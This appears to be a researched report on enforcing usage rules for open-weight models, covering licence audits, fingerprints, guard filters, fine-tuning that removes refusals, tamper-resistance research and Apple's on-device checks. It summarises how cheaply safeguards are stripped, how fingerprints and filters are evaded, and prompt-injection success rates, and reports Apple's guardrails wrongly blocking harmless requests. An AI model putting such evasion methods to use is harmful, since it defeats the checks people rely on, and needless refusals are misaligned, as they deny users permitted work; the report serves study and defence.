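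Meta is not publicly known to have obtained any remedy. It could not switch off a model running on someone else's computers, and an American contract claim poses little threat to a Chinese military institute.

A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. Klyman had already pointed out that a developer can ban military use in its public policy while negotiating an exception with a weapons manufacturer. Meta disclosed its exception, but developers do not have to. Finding a model in a weapons project, like finding Kimi inside Cursor, may therefore not prove a breach, because a private contract could permit what the published terms forbid.

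The ChatBIT researchers named Llama in their paper, so Meta did not need to detect its use. A team that wanted to hide the connection could have left the name out.

### Checking licences at scale

Most derivatives attract much less attention than Composer 2 or ChatBIT. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary developers meet even the simplest licence conditions, those of the permissive MIT, Apache and BSD licences. These licences don't limit use, but they require anyone who passes on the material to keep the licence text and copyright notices.

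The researchers started with all 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025. They kept models that at least one user had "liked", along with the models those were derived from, and traced their training datasets using information posted by developers. They then searched GitHub for programs that loaded the models, analysing the structure of the code to exclude programs that only mentioned one. They ended up with 6,664 models and 28,516 applications, linked in 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application.

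For the first test, Jewitt and colleagues selected chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all carried one of the permissive licences. These chains contained 4,077 models on Hugging Face. A scanning program compared the files published with each model against known licence texts, and the researchers counted a text as present if at least 90% of it matched. By this measure, 95.8% of the models lacked the text of the licence named in their label. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice naming an owner, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. The researchers suggest that site design contributes to the gap, because developers on Hugging Face can select a licence as a label without adding the file.

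The second test covered the few models with complete paperwork. The researchers checked 2,104 links between such a model and an application that used it. The application included the model's copyright notice in only 121 of these cases, or 5.75%.

That figure probably overstates how often developers broke a licence. The search looked for the exact wording of the notice, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, so a developer who credited the model in other words counted as a failure. The MIT licence also requires the notice only in copies of the software or substantial portions of it. Many programs contain an instruction to download a model from Hugging Face but no copy of the model, so their developers may not have to include the notice. The 95.8% figure has fewer of these problems, although the search could have missed some licence texts in unusually named files.

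The audit excluded licences with use restrictions, but if most people who publish models leave out a licence text they could easily include, they may well drop a list of forbidden uses too. Records of which model was built from which are also sparse. Only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face name a base model. Some of the others have no base model, but the listings don't show which models these are.

### Watching for forbidden uses

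A scanner can find a missing file, but it usually can't detect a forbidden use, which rarely leaves a trace in the files. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, a study of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those licences restricted how the model could be used. A team with some of the same members had found about twice that share in January 2024, though the number of models with such licences has grown since. McDuff and colleagues consider the tools for tracking adoption of these licences adequate but improvable, and describe those for tracking compliance as "severely lacking".

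Open-source projects normally find licence violations by scanning code, reviewing it by hand or relying on community reports. McDuff and colleagues say that scanning can still show that a program uses a restricted model, but is less likely to show what the program does with it. They recommend better ways for the public to report violations. They also warn that universities and small companies, where many users of the team's tool for writing licences that restrict use work, may be unable to track what happens to their models.

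Developers publish little about how they enforce their usage rules. Klyman cites a 2023 Stanford review in which all ten leading developers disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules. Only two gave users a reason when they took action against them. The usual penalties, such as closing an account, do not affect downloaded copies of a model. Twelve of the thirty developers in Klyman's own comparison openly released the weights of their main models.

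Klyman also gives a reason not to want perfect enforcement. A developer trying to catch every violation might have to monitor its users closely, which would reduce their privacy. With an on-device model, the phone might have to send the developer reports about private conversations, which would defeat one of the main reasons for running the model on the phone.

### How a fingerprint works

A fingerprint is a detectable trait that can link a derivative model to its original. Kimi's tokenizer served as a crude fingerprint. Researchers have developed better ones, which a developer either plants in a model before release or measures in an existing model.

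To plant a fingerprint, the developer chooses some secret prompts and an unusual reply to each, then fine-tunes the model to give those replies. Xu and colleagues described this method in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) and tried it on eleven models. McDuff and colleagues mention it as a possible basis for tracking licence violations. If the company with the small assistant did this before release, it could later send the secret prompts to a suspicious diagnosis app and look for the expected replies.

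Several matches are far more convincing than one. Suppose an unrelated model has a one in ten chance of giving the expected reply to any particular prompt. If the prompts are independent, the chance that it gives all eight expected replies to eight prompts is one in 100 million. The developer should deposit the prompts and replies with a neutral party before releasing the model. Otherwise it could search somebody else's model for odd replies and claim to have planted them.

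The developer also has to be able to send a secret prompt to the suspect model and read its answer, which can be difficult even with a public product. Cursor sends Composer 2 general instructions, tool descriptions and information about recent files with each request. The secret prompt would have to work amid all that text, on a model that Cursor has trained intensively to write code. If the product filters or rewrites the model's replies, the developer may never see the expected answer.

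Measured fingerprints need no preparation, so a developer can use them for a model it has already released. One method compares the weights directly. Zeng and colleagues found in *HuRef* (2024) that the overall direction of a model's weights, treated as one very long list of numbers, hardly changes during later training, even substantial training on new text. The weights of two models trained from separate starting points have different directions. Another method, *REEF* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), feeds the same text to both models and compares the patterns of activity inside them.

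These comparisons generally require a copy of the suspect model. They can be used on a derivative posted on Hugging Face, but an outsider could not have used them on Composer 2, which Cursor keeps on servers. A developer can only test a model like that by sending it prompts and examining the outputs. Meta could not use either method on ChatBIT unless the researchers published the model or gave access to it.

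### Ordinary fine-tuning and deliberate removal

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, roughly 100 times as many as earlier methods had managed, without degrading its general performance. The fingerprints persisted after fine-tuning on standard instruction data, a routine form of customisation.

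Having many fingerprints helps because the developer needs only one to survive. If each survives with probability r, the chance that at least one of n tested fingerprints still works is 1 − (1 − r)^n, again assuming independence. Even if only 10% survive, testing 50 gives a 99.5% chance of finding one that works. Because a single match may be the only evidence, each expected reply must be extremely unlikely to come from an unrelated model. Having many fingerprints also lets the developer discard each prompt after using it, since the operator of the suspect model may have recorded it.

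Someone who sets out to remove a fingerprint may still be able to, even if it survives ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues report in *MEraser* (2025) that they completely removed planted fingerprints with fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the models kept their performance. The ChatBIT researchers used about a hundred times as much data to adapt Llama.

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues ran a broader test. They took the position of a dishonest company that runs the model and wants to avoid identification, whereas earlier evaluations, they note, had mostly considered changes a well-meaning user might make. They defeated all ten recent fingerprinting schemes they examined, and the models remained useful to customers. Some of these researchers also design fingerprints, so they had no obvious interest in making the technique look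 weak.

Fingerprints are therefore better suited to finding careless or indifferent users than determined ones. Cursor left Kimi's name in its own model identifier, and many of the developers in the licence audit were probably unaware of the rules rather than evading them. A fingerprint could help a licensor find such people and ask them to comply. (OML, a scheme for charging people to use released models, relies on planted fingerprints for a related purpose.) But a group that knows the licence forbids what it is building has good reason to remove the fingerprint, and removal has taken little effort so far.

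### The derivative, its operator and its use

Even a perfect fingerprint would only show that one model came from another. For most licence claims, the developer must also identify who is running the derivative, and enforcing a use restriction requires evidence of how they use it. These facts came from different sources in the two cases above, and would be harder to establish for the clinic that uses a fine-tuned assistant to diagnose patients.

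| Case | Evidence that a derivative exists | Evidence of who runs it | Evidence of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Internal model name and matching tokenizer, then Cursor's confirmation | Cursor sells it under its own brand | Cursor advertises it for coding |
| ChatBIT | The researchers' own paper | The paper names the institutes that built it, but not any operator | The paper describes a military purpose, but does not establish actual deployment |
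| Assistant in a clinic | Possibly a fingerprint, if the company can question the model | The clinic's name, if the app is public | Patient records, staff or a complaint |

Learning that Composer 2 was derived from Kimi K2.5 was enough to check for a breach, because Cursor had already said publicly who ran it and why. In the clinic's case, the company might recognise its assistant at once but still not know whether doctors use it to diagnose patients or to draft appointment letters. Only diagnosis breaks the licence, and the weights could be identical in both cases.

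Finding out how a company uses a model can take an investigation like the congressional one, in which the committees obtained documents, written responses and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they learned that Airbnb uses a fine-tuned model to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and that DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. No fingerprint could have revealed what Airbnb uses its model for internally. A licensor has no comparable power to demand documents unless it sues, and it needs some evidence to do that.

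The committees' recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. If Cursor had filled in such a list honestly, it would have exposed Kimi in Composer 2 without Fynn's help. The list would not show how a product is used, such as what a clinic asks its assistant.

McDuff and colleagues expect that developers who cannot trace their models, or who can trace them but cannot spot violations, may instead try to make the models perform badly in the areas they want to restrict.

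## Safeguards shipped with open weights, from Stable Diffusion and Llama 2 to 2026

Developers can ship several technical safeguards with open weights, one of which is to make the model perform badly in a restricted area. Stable Diffusion came with an image filter in 2022, and Meta's Llama 2 came with trained refusals in 2023. Researchers have since measured how much money, data and computing it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights, and have tried to increase those amounts.

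### Filters that run beside the model

Stable Diffusion's image filter is a short program that checks each image after the model generates it. The developers did not document the filter, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) worked out its design from the public code. The filter uses a second model, OpenAI's CLIP, to convert the image into a list of numbers. CLIP gives similar lists to pictures and captions with similar meanings, so the program can compare the image with 17 stored lists, each representing a forbidden concept. If the cosine similarity between the image's list and any stored list is above the threshold for that concept, the program blacks out the image. Three more lists represent depictions of children. If an image is close to any of these, the program applies stricter thresholds for the 17 forbidden concepts.

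The developers published these numbers but not the words they represented, to limit users' exposure to explicit material. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter did not check for violence and could enforce very little of what Stable Diffusion's licence forbids. It also blocked harmless pictures. When the prompt described Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked eight of 15 images, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden.

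A user running the model on their own computer could bypass even a much better filter. The program generates an image with the model and then passes it to the filter, but the weights work equally well without the filter. The user can therefore remove the check from the program or load the weights into a different program that lacks it. Stable Diffusion's developers had given researchers the model without the filter, which they added three days before the public release.

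For text, the equivalent is a guard model, a language model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) and Google's ShieldGemma (2024) learned their main categories of harm during training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) instead takes a written policy as input each time it runs and reasons about whether a message breaks it. The company with the small assistant could write that the assistant may explain a prescription label but may not tell patients what illness they have, and could change the wording the next day without retraining.

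A written policy suits a usage rule much better than 17 fixed concepts do. But the surrounding program supplies the policy to the guard, so anyone who controls that program can rewrite the policy or remove the guard. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) adds that guard models are useful in a deployed product but cannot stop anyone from retraining the weights.

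A guard does restrict people who use the model on somebody else's server. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, with the official weights running at another host, where there was none. The filter belonged to the service and did not travel with the weights. (On a phone, the maker of the operating system can be in a similar position to Moonshot.)

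The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests that guards may add less protection than they seem to. If a guard mostly catches requests that the model already refuses, it gives little protection against the harmful requests that the model wrongly answers. After further training, one guard in the study flagged 95% of a group of such requests, but it raised false alarms on 4.8% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, compared with 0 to 4% for guards without the extra training. The overlap becomes useful if somebody trains away the model's refusals, because the guard can then catch much of what the model used to refuse.

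### Why a few examples can undo a refusal

Developers usually train a model to refuse after it has learned language and facts from an enormous body of text, so the weights already contain whatever it learned about the forbidden subject. They show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this kind of safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

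Fine-tuning looks for a small change to the weights that makes a set of example answers more likely. In symbols, it chooses the change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where θ stands for the existing weights, uᵢ for a request and aᵢ for the answer that the trainer wants. If every example answer complies with a harmful request, the model could in principle learn to comply with those requests only. In practice it becomes more compliant in general, probably because one shared tendency produces refusals on many different subjects.

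Direct edits to a model's weights support this explanation. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) describes an edit that targets a single direction, or pattern, in the internal activity of a model with 320 billion weights. The unedited model refused 92% to 100% of prompts on six of seven harmful test sets. After the edit, it refused between 8% and 48% across all seven. Of 799 prompts, the edited model stopped refusing 546, nearly always complying instead, and started refusing two. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) discusses this kind of edit, called abliteration, as a problem for counter-terrorism.

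### Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions based on the uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, so their experiment tested how well safety training enforces usage rules. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that scored 5.

They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's customisation service, for less than $0.20. The share of highly harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the same ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3%. The ten-example Llama run took only five training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

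Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals, though by less. With Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5's rate of highly harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the training data reduced GPT-3.5's rate to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better. So a firm that trains an assistant to sound friendlier should test it again afterwards, even if it has taken precautions.

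In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained an adapter for a much larger version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights. They used a single graphics processor and a budget of under $200, including the cost of producing the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the modified model refused five (0.6%).

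The modified model's general ability did not decline. Its score went from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from 82% to 83% on a test of common-sense reasoning. It also answered most requests that would infringe copyright, a category the researchers had left out of the training examples. Lermen and colleagues did not publish the modified weights, the training data or the exact method.

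The price soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-weight version in five minutes for less than 50 cents. The paper estimates that this kind of work took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. It also notes that the resulting adapter is a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama. Once one person has done the training and shared the file, others can use it at almost no cost.

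### Models from 2025 and 2026

Safeguards in newer models have not withstood fine-tuning much better. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 paper by Yong and colleagues, in which about $500 of fine-tuning stripped the safeguards from Kimi K2.5, the model behind Cursor's Composer 2. The model appeared to keep nearly all of its capabilities. The $500 cost is far more than the $2.50 for Llama 3, but Kimi K2.5 is a far larger model.

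Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, but it kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. The UK AI Security Institute also says that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply.

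Some models can be misused with little or no modification. In July 2026 the Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released the weights. Forkast (2026) reports that the model's safeguards failed to block offensive cyber operations.

### Tamper resistance as a budget

Tamper resistance is measured by how many examples, how many training steps and how much computing an attacker needs to restore a forbidden ability. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare it with the way testers certify safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts, and a claim about a model's safeguards needs similar limits.

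A safeguard only needs to resist attackers with less computing power than it takes to train a model from scratch, since anyone with that much could train one without the safeguard. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore assume an attacker who will use only a small fraction of the original training compute. Their method, TAR ("tampering attack resistance"), is meant to make the model hard to fine-tune towards a forbidden ability.

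TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training that scrambles its internal response to text about weapons. The developer then rehearses attacks. In each round, the training program fine-tunes the model on dangerous material for 64 steps and measures how much the attack achieved. It then adjusts the starting weights so that the same kind of attack would achieve less. The program aims to minimise

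λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

The first term is the average success of the rehearsed attacks on the weights θ. The second measures damage to the model's ordinary abilities, and the λs set how much each term counts. For weapons knowledge, the first term is smallest when the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text are as uncertain as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

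WMDP tests expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous, using multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, mostly of 500 steps, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with other safeguards rose to between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 percentage points on average.

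TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against Llama 3 with its normal safety training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### The re-tests of TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the attacks with TAR's own code and published model, running each five times and changing only the random order of the training examples. The original results were within the range they found, but the best run of each attack brought the biology score above 60%, close to the level of the unprotected model. Counting the best run is fair because an attacker can also keep the most successful of several attempts, and five attempts need only five times the compute of one.

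The researchers found that much of TAR's protection came from making the first few steps of an attack so unstable that they damaged the model. Common adjustments to the training settings smoothed those steps and made the attack more reliable. Fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was meant to leave alone also brought back much of the lost score, so a firm could restore the forbidden knowledge without intending to.

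One version of the TAR model still had the knowledge. It scored near chance when the researchers asked the test questions in the standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but often produced gibberish in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. The original evaluation missed this damage because it used a narrower set of tests.

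RepNoise, a similar method that aims to replace a model's internal representation of harmful material with noise, also failed when the researchers repeated its evaluation with different random orders. They still consider both methods early progress that may make attacks harder in some cases. The TAR paper's claims have also narrowed, from resistance for up to 5,000 steps, as the critique describes them, to hundreds in the current version.

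All these tests used fine-tuning, but attackers may have easier options. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that recent safeguards improve on ordinary models but leave harmful knowledge from the original training in place. It proposes simulating abliteration during safety training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning.

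Safeguards are difficult to compare when every paper uses its own set of attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field. It provides a common set of nine attacks and tests 21 open-weight models against them.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological weapons. Rando and colleagues had similarly argued in 2022 that careful selection of training images would probably work better than any output filter.

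The filter first searches each document for words on a list drawn from 24,453 specialist papers. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these words to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then determines which of the rest to remove. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training, or about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

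The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version of the WMDP biology test, in which the model cannot compare the possible answers. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models still showed substantial resistance after being fine-tuned on the specialist papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Existing safeguards added after training had lasted a few hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, one of the strongest earlier methods.

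| Safeguard and model | Attacker's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 10 examples, 5 steps | Highly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50.0% |
| Refusals, Llama 2 (70 billion) | One processor, under $200 | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
| Refusals, Llama 3 (70 billion) | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | Safety training removed |
| TAR, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1,000 steps, best of five attempts | Biology score rose from about 25% to over 60% |
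| Filtered data (6.9 billion) | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance throughout |

The filtered models withstood 2,000 times as many fine-tuning steps as it took to weaken Llama 2's refusals, but the difference in cost is less impressive. Each attack on the filtered models ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour that the Olmo 3 paper assumed for a slightly older chip, each attack would cost $68, so $100 is a reasonable estimate. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more.

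They think the training data would be the larger obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and an attacker might have to find experts and spend tens of thousands of dollars to assemble good material on a truly dangerous subject. Undoing a refusal, by contrast, takes only a few examples of compliance. Filtering is therefore a weak safeguard when the missing knowledge is in a textbook and a stronger one when it is hard to find. An attacker's lack of technical skill may offer less protection over time. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once an AI model can help with the engineering, tamper resistance is mostly a question of how much the attacker has to pay.

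Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied to it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they did well on the test. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. The researchers also tried teaching models false facts about biological weapons, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

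*Deep Ignorance* tested small models that were less capable than other open models of their size, and it measured multiple-choice knowledge, not practical help with a weapon. Two other results suggest that filtering will not always work as well. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability. The model still had a lot of biology data to learn from, so this result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, but it suggests that partial filtering achieves little. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering worked well and selectively in open-weight protein models, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". One possible reason is that an attacker can collect biological sequences from public databases more easily than specialist writing about weapons.

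### Testing a model as if its safeguards will fail

For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the refusals and tested how dangerous the result could be. It imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues first trained away the refusals. They then trained the model to do as well as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and separately in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges.

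The version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal test but one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short of "High" in both biology and cybersecurity.

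OpenAI also compared the model with what people could already download. On external biology tests, the fine-tuned version scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. OpenAI did not give rival models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger. But if each developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the best open model available, the accepted level of danger can rise a little with every release.

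A test like this informs the decision whether to release a model but does not strengthen its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published the month before gpt-oss came out, reported no public sign that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing how dangerous their models became without safeguards. The stakes are higher than for a model on a server because an update helps only if users choose to install it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. The same paper adds that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

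### Which usage rules these safeguards can serve

Filtering works best against precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data and that few legitimate users need. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it worked for biological weapons but not for toxic language, which a model can produce without specialist knowledge. In their own tests, models trained on data without toxic and other harmful text were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour.

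Most licence restrictions, including the common bans on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, cover misuse of general abilities rather than knowledge that a developer could leave out of the model. Surveillance is a clear example, because the ability that lets Airbnb's model summarise support calls would also let a government summarise intercepted ones. A developer could not remove that ability to prevent surveillance without also ruining the model for Airbnb.

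Trained refusals have a different problem with surveillance, which is that a transcript and a request for a summary usually don't show who recorded the call or why. A model can refuse a user who openly describes an illegal purpose, and this may deter some careless users. Others can leave the purpose out, so they may not need to remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

The ban on diagnosis is an intermediate case, because the assistant needs some of the same specialist knowledge for its permitted tasks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted models keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' models can consult. A similar arrangement might help here. The company could leave detailed medical text out of the assistant's training and give approved clinics access to a medical database on its own server, which it would still control after losing control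 of the weights. But medical knowledge is easy to find, and a user could give the assistant textbook pages instead.

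## Apple's on-device model and its usage checks

Anyone who downloads open weights can run them without the filter that came with them. Apple avoids this problem by building its model into the operating system. Since 2025, other companies' apps have been able to use the model through the Foundation Models framework, which passes an app's request to the operating system and returns the answer. The app doesn't load the weights, so Apple can put a policy engine between the app and the model, even though the user owns the phone.

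Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion weights, according to a technical overview (Apple, 2025). Apple compressed most of them to 2 bits each, so they take up roughly 750 megabytes. The model can summarise, rewrite and classify text, but Apple did not design it as a chatbot for general knowledge. Apple has since released newer models, and the third generation combines its own technology with Google's Gemini, according to heise online's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers*. Most descriptions of the checks below date from 2025, but developers who tried test versions of iOS 27 in 2026 met the same kind of filter.

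### One request from start to finish

Suppose a firm uses Apple's model in an iPhone symptom diary. The firm wants the app to help people record how they feel, but not to diagnose them. A user types that they have had a rash and a fever for three days and asks for the cause.

Before the user types anything, the app gives the model standing instructions on how to behave. For example, they might tell the model to ask about symptoms and suggest seeing a doctor. Apple's talk for app developers, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), explains that Apple trained the model to obey instructions over prompts, which can come from the user. It adds that safety instructions are "not bulletproof" and tells developers never to put a user's words into the instructions, because the model would give them the same priority as the developer's own.

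The user's question then goes to an input filter. Apple treats the instructions, the prompt and any tool calls as input. (A tool is a function that lets the model fetch information through the app, such as last week's diary entries.) The filter is software separate from the language model; Apple refers to "guardrail models" that intercept harmful prompts, and says it gave them extra training data for each language. If the filter finds the input harmful, the request stops and the app receives an error.

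If the input passes the filter, the model writes an answer. An operating system background process handles at least part of this work. It can also force the answer into a format the app specifies, such as a list with a date and a symptom in each entry. Apple calls this guided generation. The model has also had safety training, so it may refuse a request that passed the filter.

An output filter then checks the answer. Apple's filter is meant to block harmful answers even when somebody has written a prompt to get past the input filter. The app receives either the answer or an error and decides what to show. If there is an error and a user is waiting, Apple suggests that the app say it can't process the request and perhaps offer an alternative. If the app started the task without being asked, it can ignore the error.

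Developers have tried to infer further details from the requests that fail. Two discussions on Apple's developer forum are especially useful: *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, which began with the 2025 betas, and *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, from the iOS 27 betas.

| Stage | What Apple documents | What outsiders have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | It checks instructions, prompts and tool calls | Which subjects trigger it (one developer suspected a rule about politics, because real country names failed) |
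| Model | A system process handles the decoding of answers | That the app never has the weights in its own memory |
| Output filter | It blocks harmful answers even if the prompt passed | Which filter stopped a request, because the error a developer described could refer to the input or the output |
| Result | The app gets an answer or an error | Which words caused the error |

### What Apple leaves to the app

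The question about the rash would probably pass both filters, because Apple designed them to block harmful content and the question is not harmful in the usual sense. The rule against diagnosis is the firm's own, so the firm has to enforce it.

Apple suggests several ways to do this. The firm can add the rule to the instructions, or place the user's words inside a prompt it has written. It can block certain keywords or train its own classifier to recognise requests for a diagnosis. It can also limit users to a list of ready-made prompts, such as "Summarise my week". The list gives the firm the most control over what people ask, but it makes the diary less flexible, and the user's entries still reach the model.

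Apple compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a problem gets through only where the holes line up. Suppose the input filter misses 30% of harmful requests and the output filter misses 30% of harmful answers. If their errors were unrelated, 9% of attempts would pass both. The real share is likely to be higher, because one company built both filters and they may well fail on the same subjects. The firm's own classifier can help more than a third general filter would, because it checks for something that Apple's filters don't.

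### Tests with hostile prompts

In June 2025, the month Apple announced the framework, the security company CyCraft tested the model with 196 attempts at prompt injection, which is input written to make a model ignore its instructions. Apple's safeguards blocked 138 of them (70.4%). In April 2026, researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind a large security conference, reported that 76% of their 100 attack prompts succeeded. Apple fixed the weakness in version 26.4 of its operating systems.

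These results show that someone who sets out to get past the checks has had a fair chance of succeeding without tampering with the weights. They don't show that the filters got worse between the two tests, because the testers used different prompts. They also don't show how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, because testers pick prompts that seem likely to work.

When this happens, Apple has an advantage over the developer of an open-weight model, because it can repair a filter through an ordinary system update. The old filter then remains only on devices whose owners haven't installed the update.

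### False refusals

A stricter filter would stop more attacks, but developers have complained that Apple's filters already block too much. *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* opens with a developer whose news reader could not summarise many mainstream political articles. The developer later added that the model rejected any article about somebody dying. Another developer, experimenting with an offline assistant for campers, found that the guardrails rejected more than half of the prompts, including questions about purifying water and where to pitch a tent.

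In the third test version of 2025, the filters wrongly blocked the question "What is the capital of France?" The developer who noticed this got the same result with other real countries, but the model answered when asked about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. In the fourth test version, the model answered both kinds of question.

The filters can still block harmless requests because of a name. In 2026, the developer of a snooker app found that the filters in a test version of iOS 27 blocked the request "Tell me about Judd Trump", which referred to a professional snooker player. The app was supplying verified facts about players from its own server. Another developer reported frequent errors on harmless song analysis with a model on Apple's servers, where the filters sometimes blocked a request and sometimes allowed an identical one.

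These reports come from people who went to a forum because something had failed, and most concern unfinished software, so we can't use them to estimate the overall rate of false refusals. But they show that the filters have reacted to a name or a topic regardless of what the user wanted. When one developer tested an app with a personal journal, the filters rejected a discussion of a violent crime against a friend, which is the sort of thing people write in a journal.

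Some false refusals are unavoidable if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 70% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly block 70 and wrongly block 999, so about 93% of its refusals would be mistakes.

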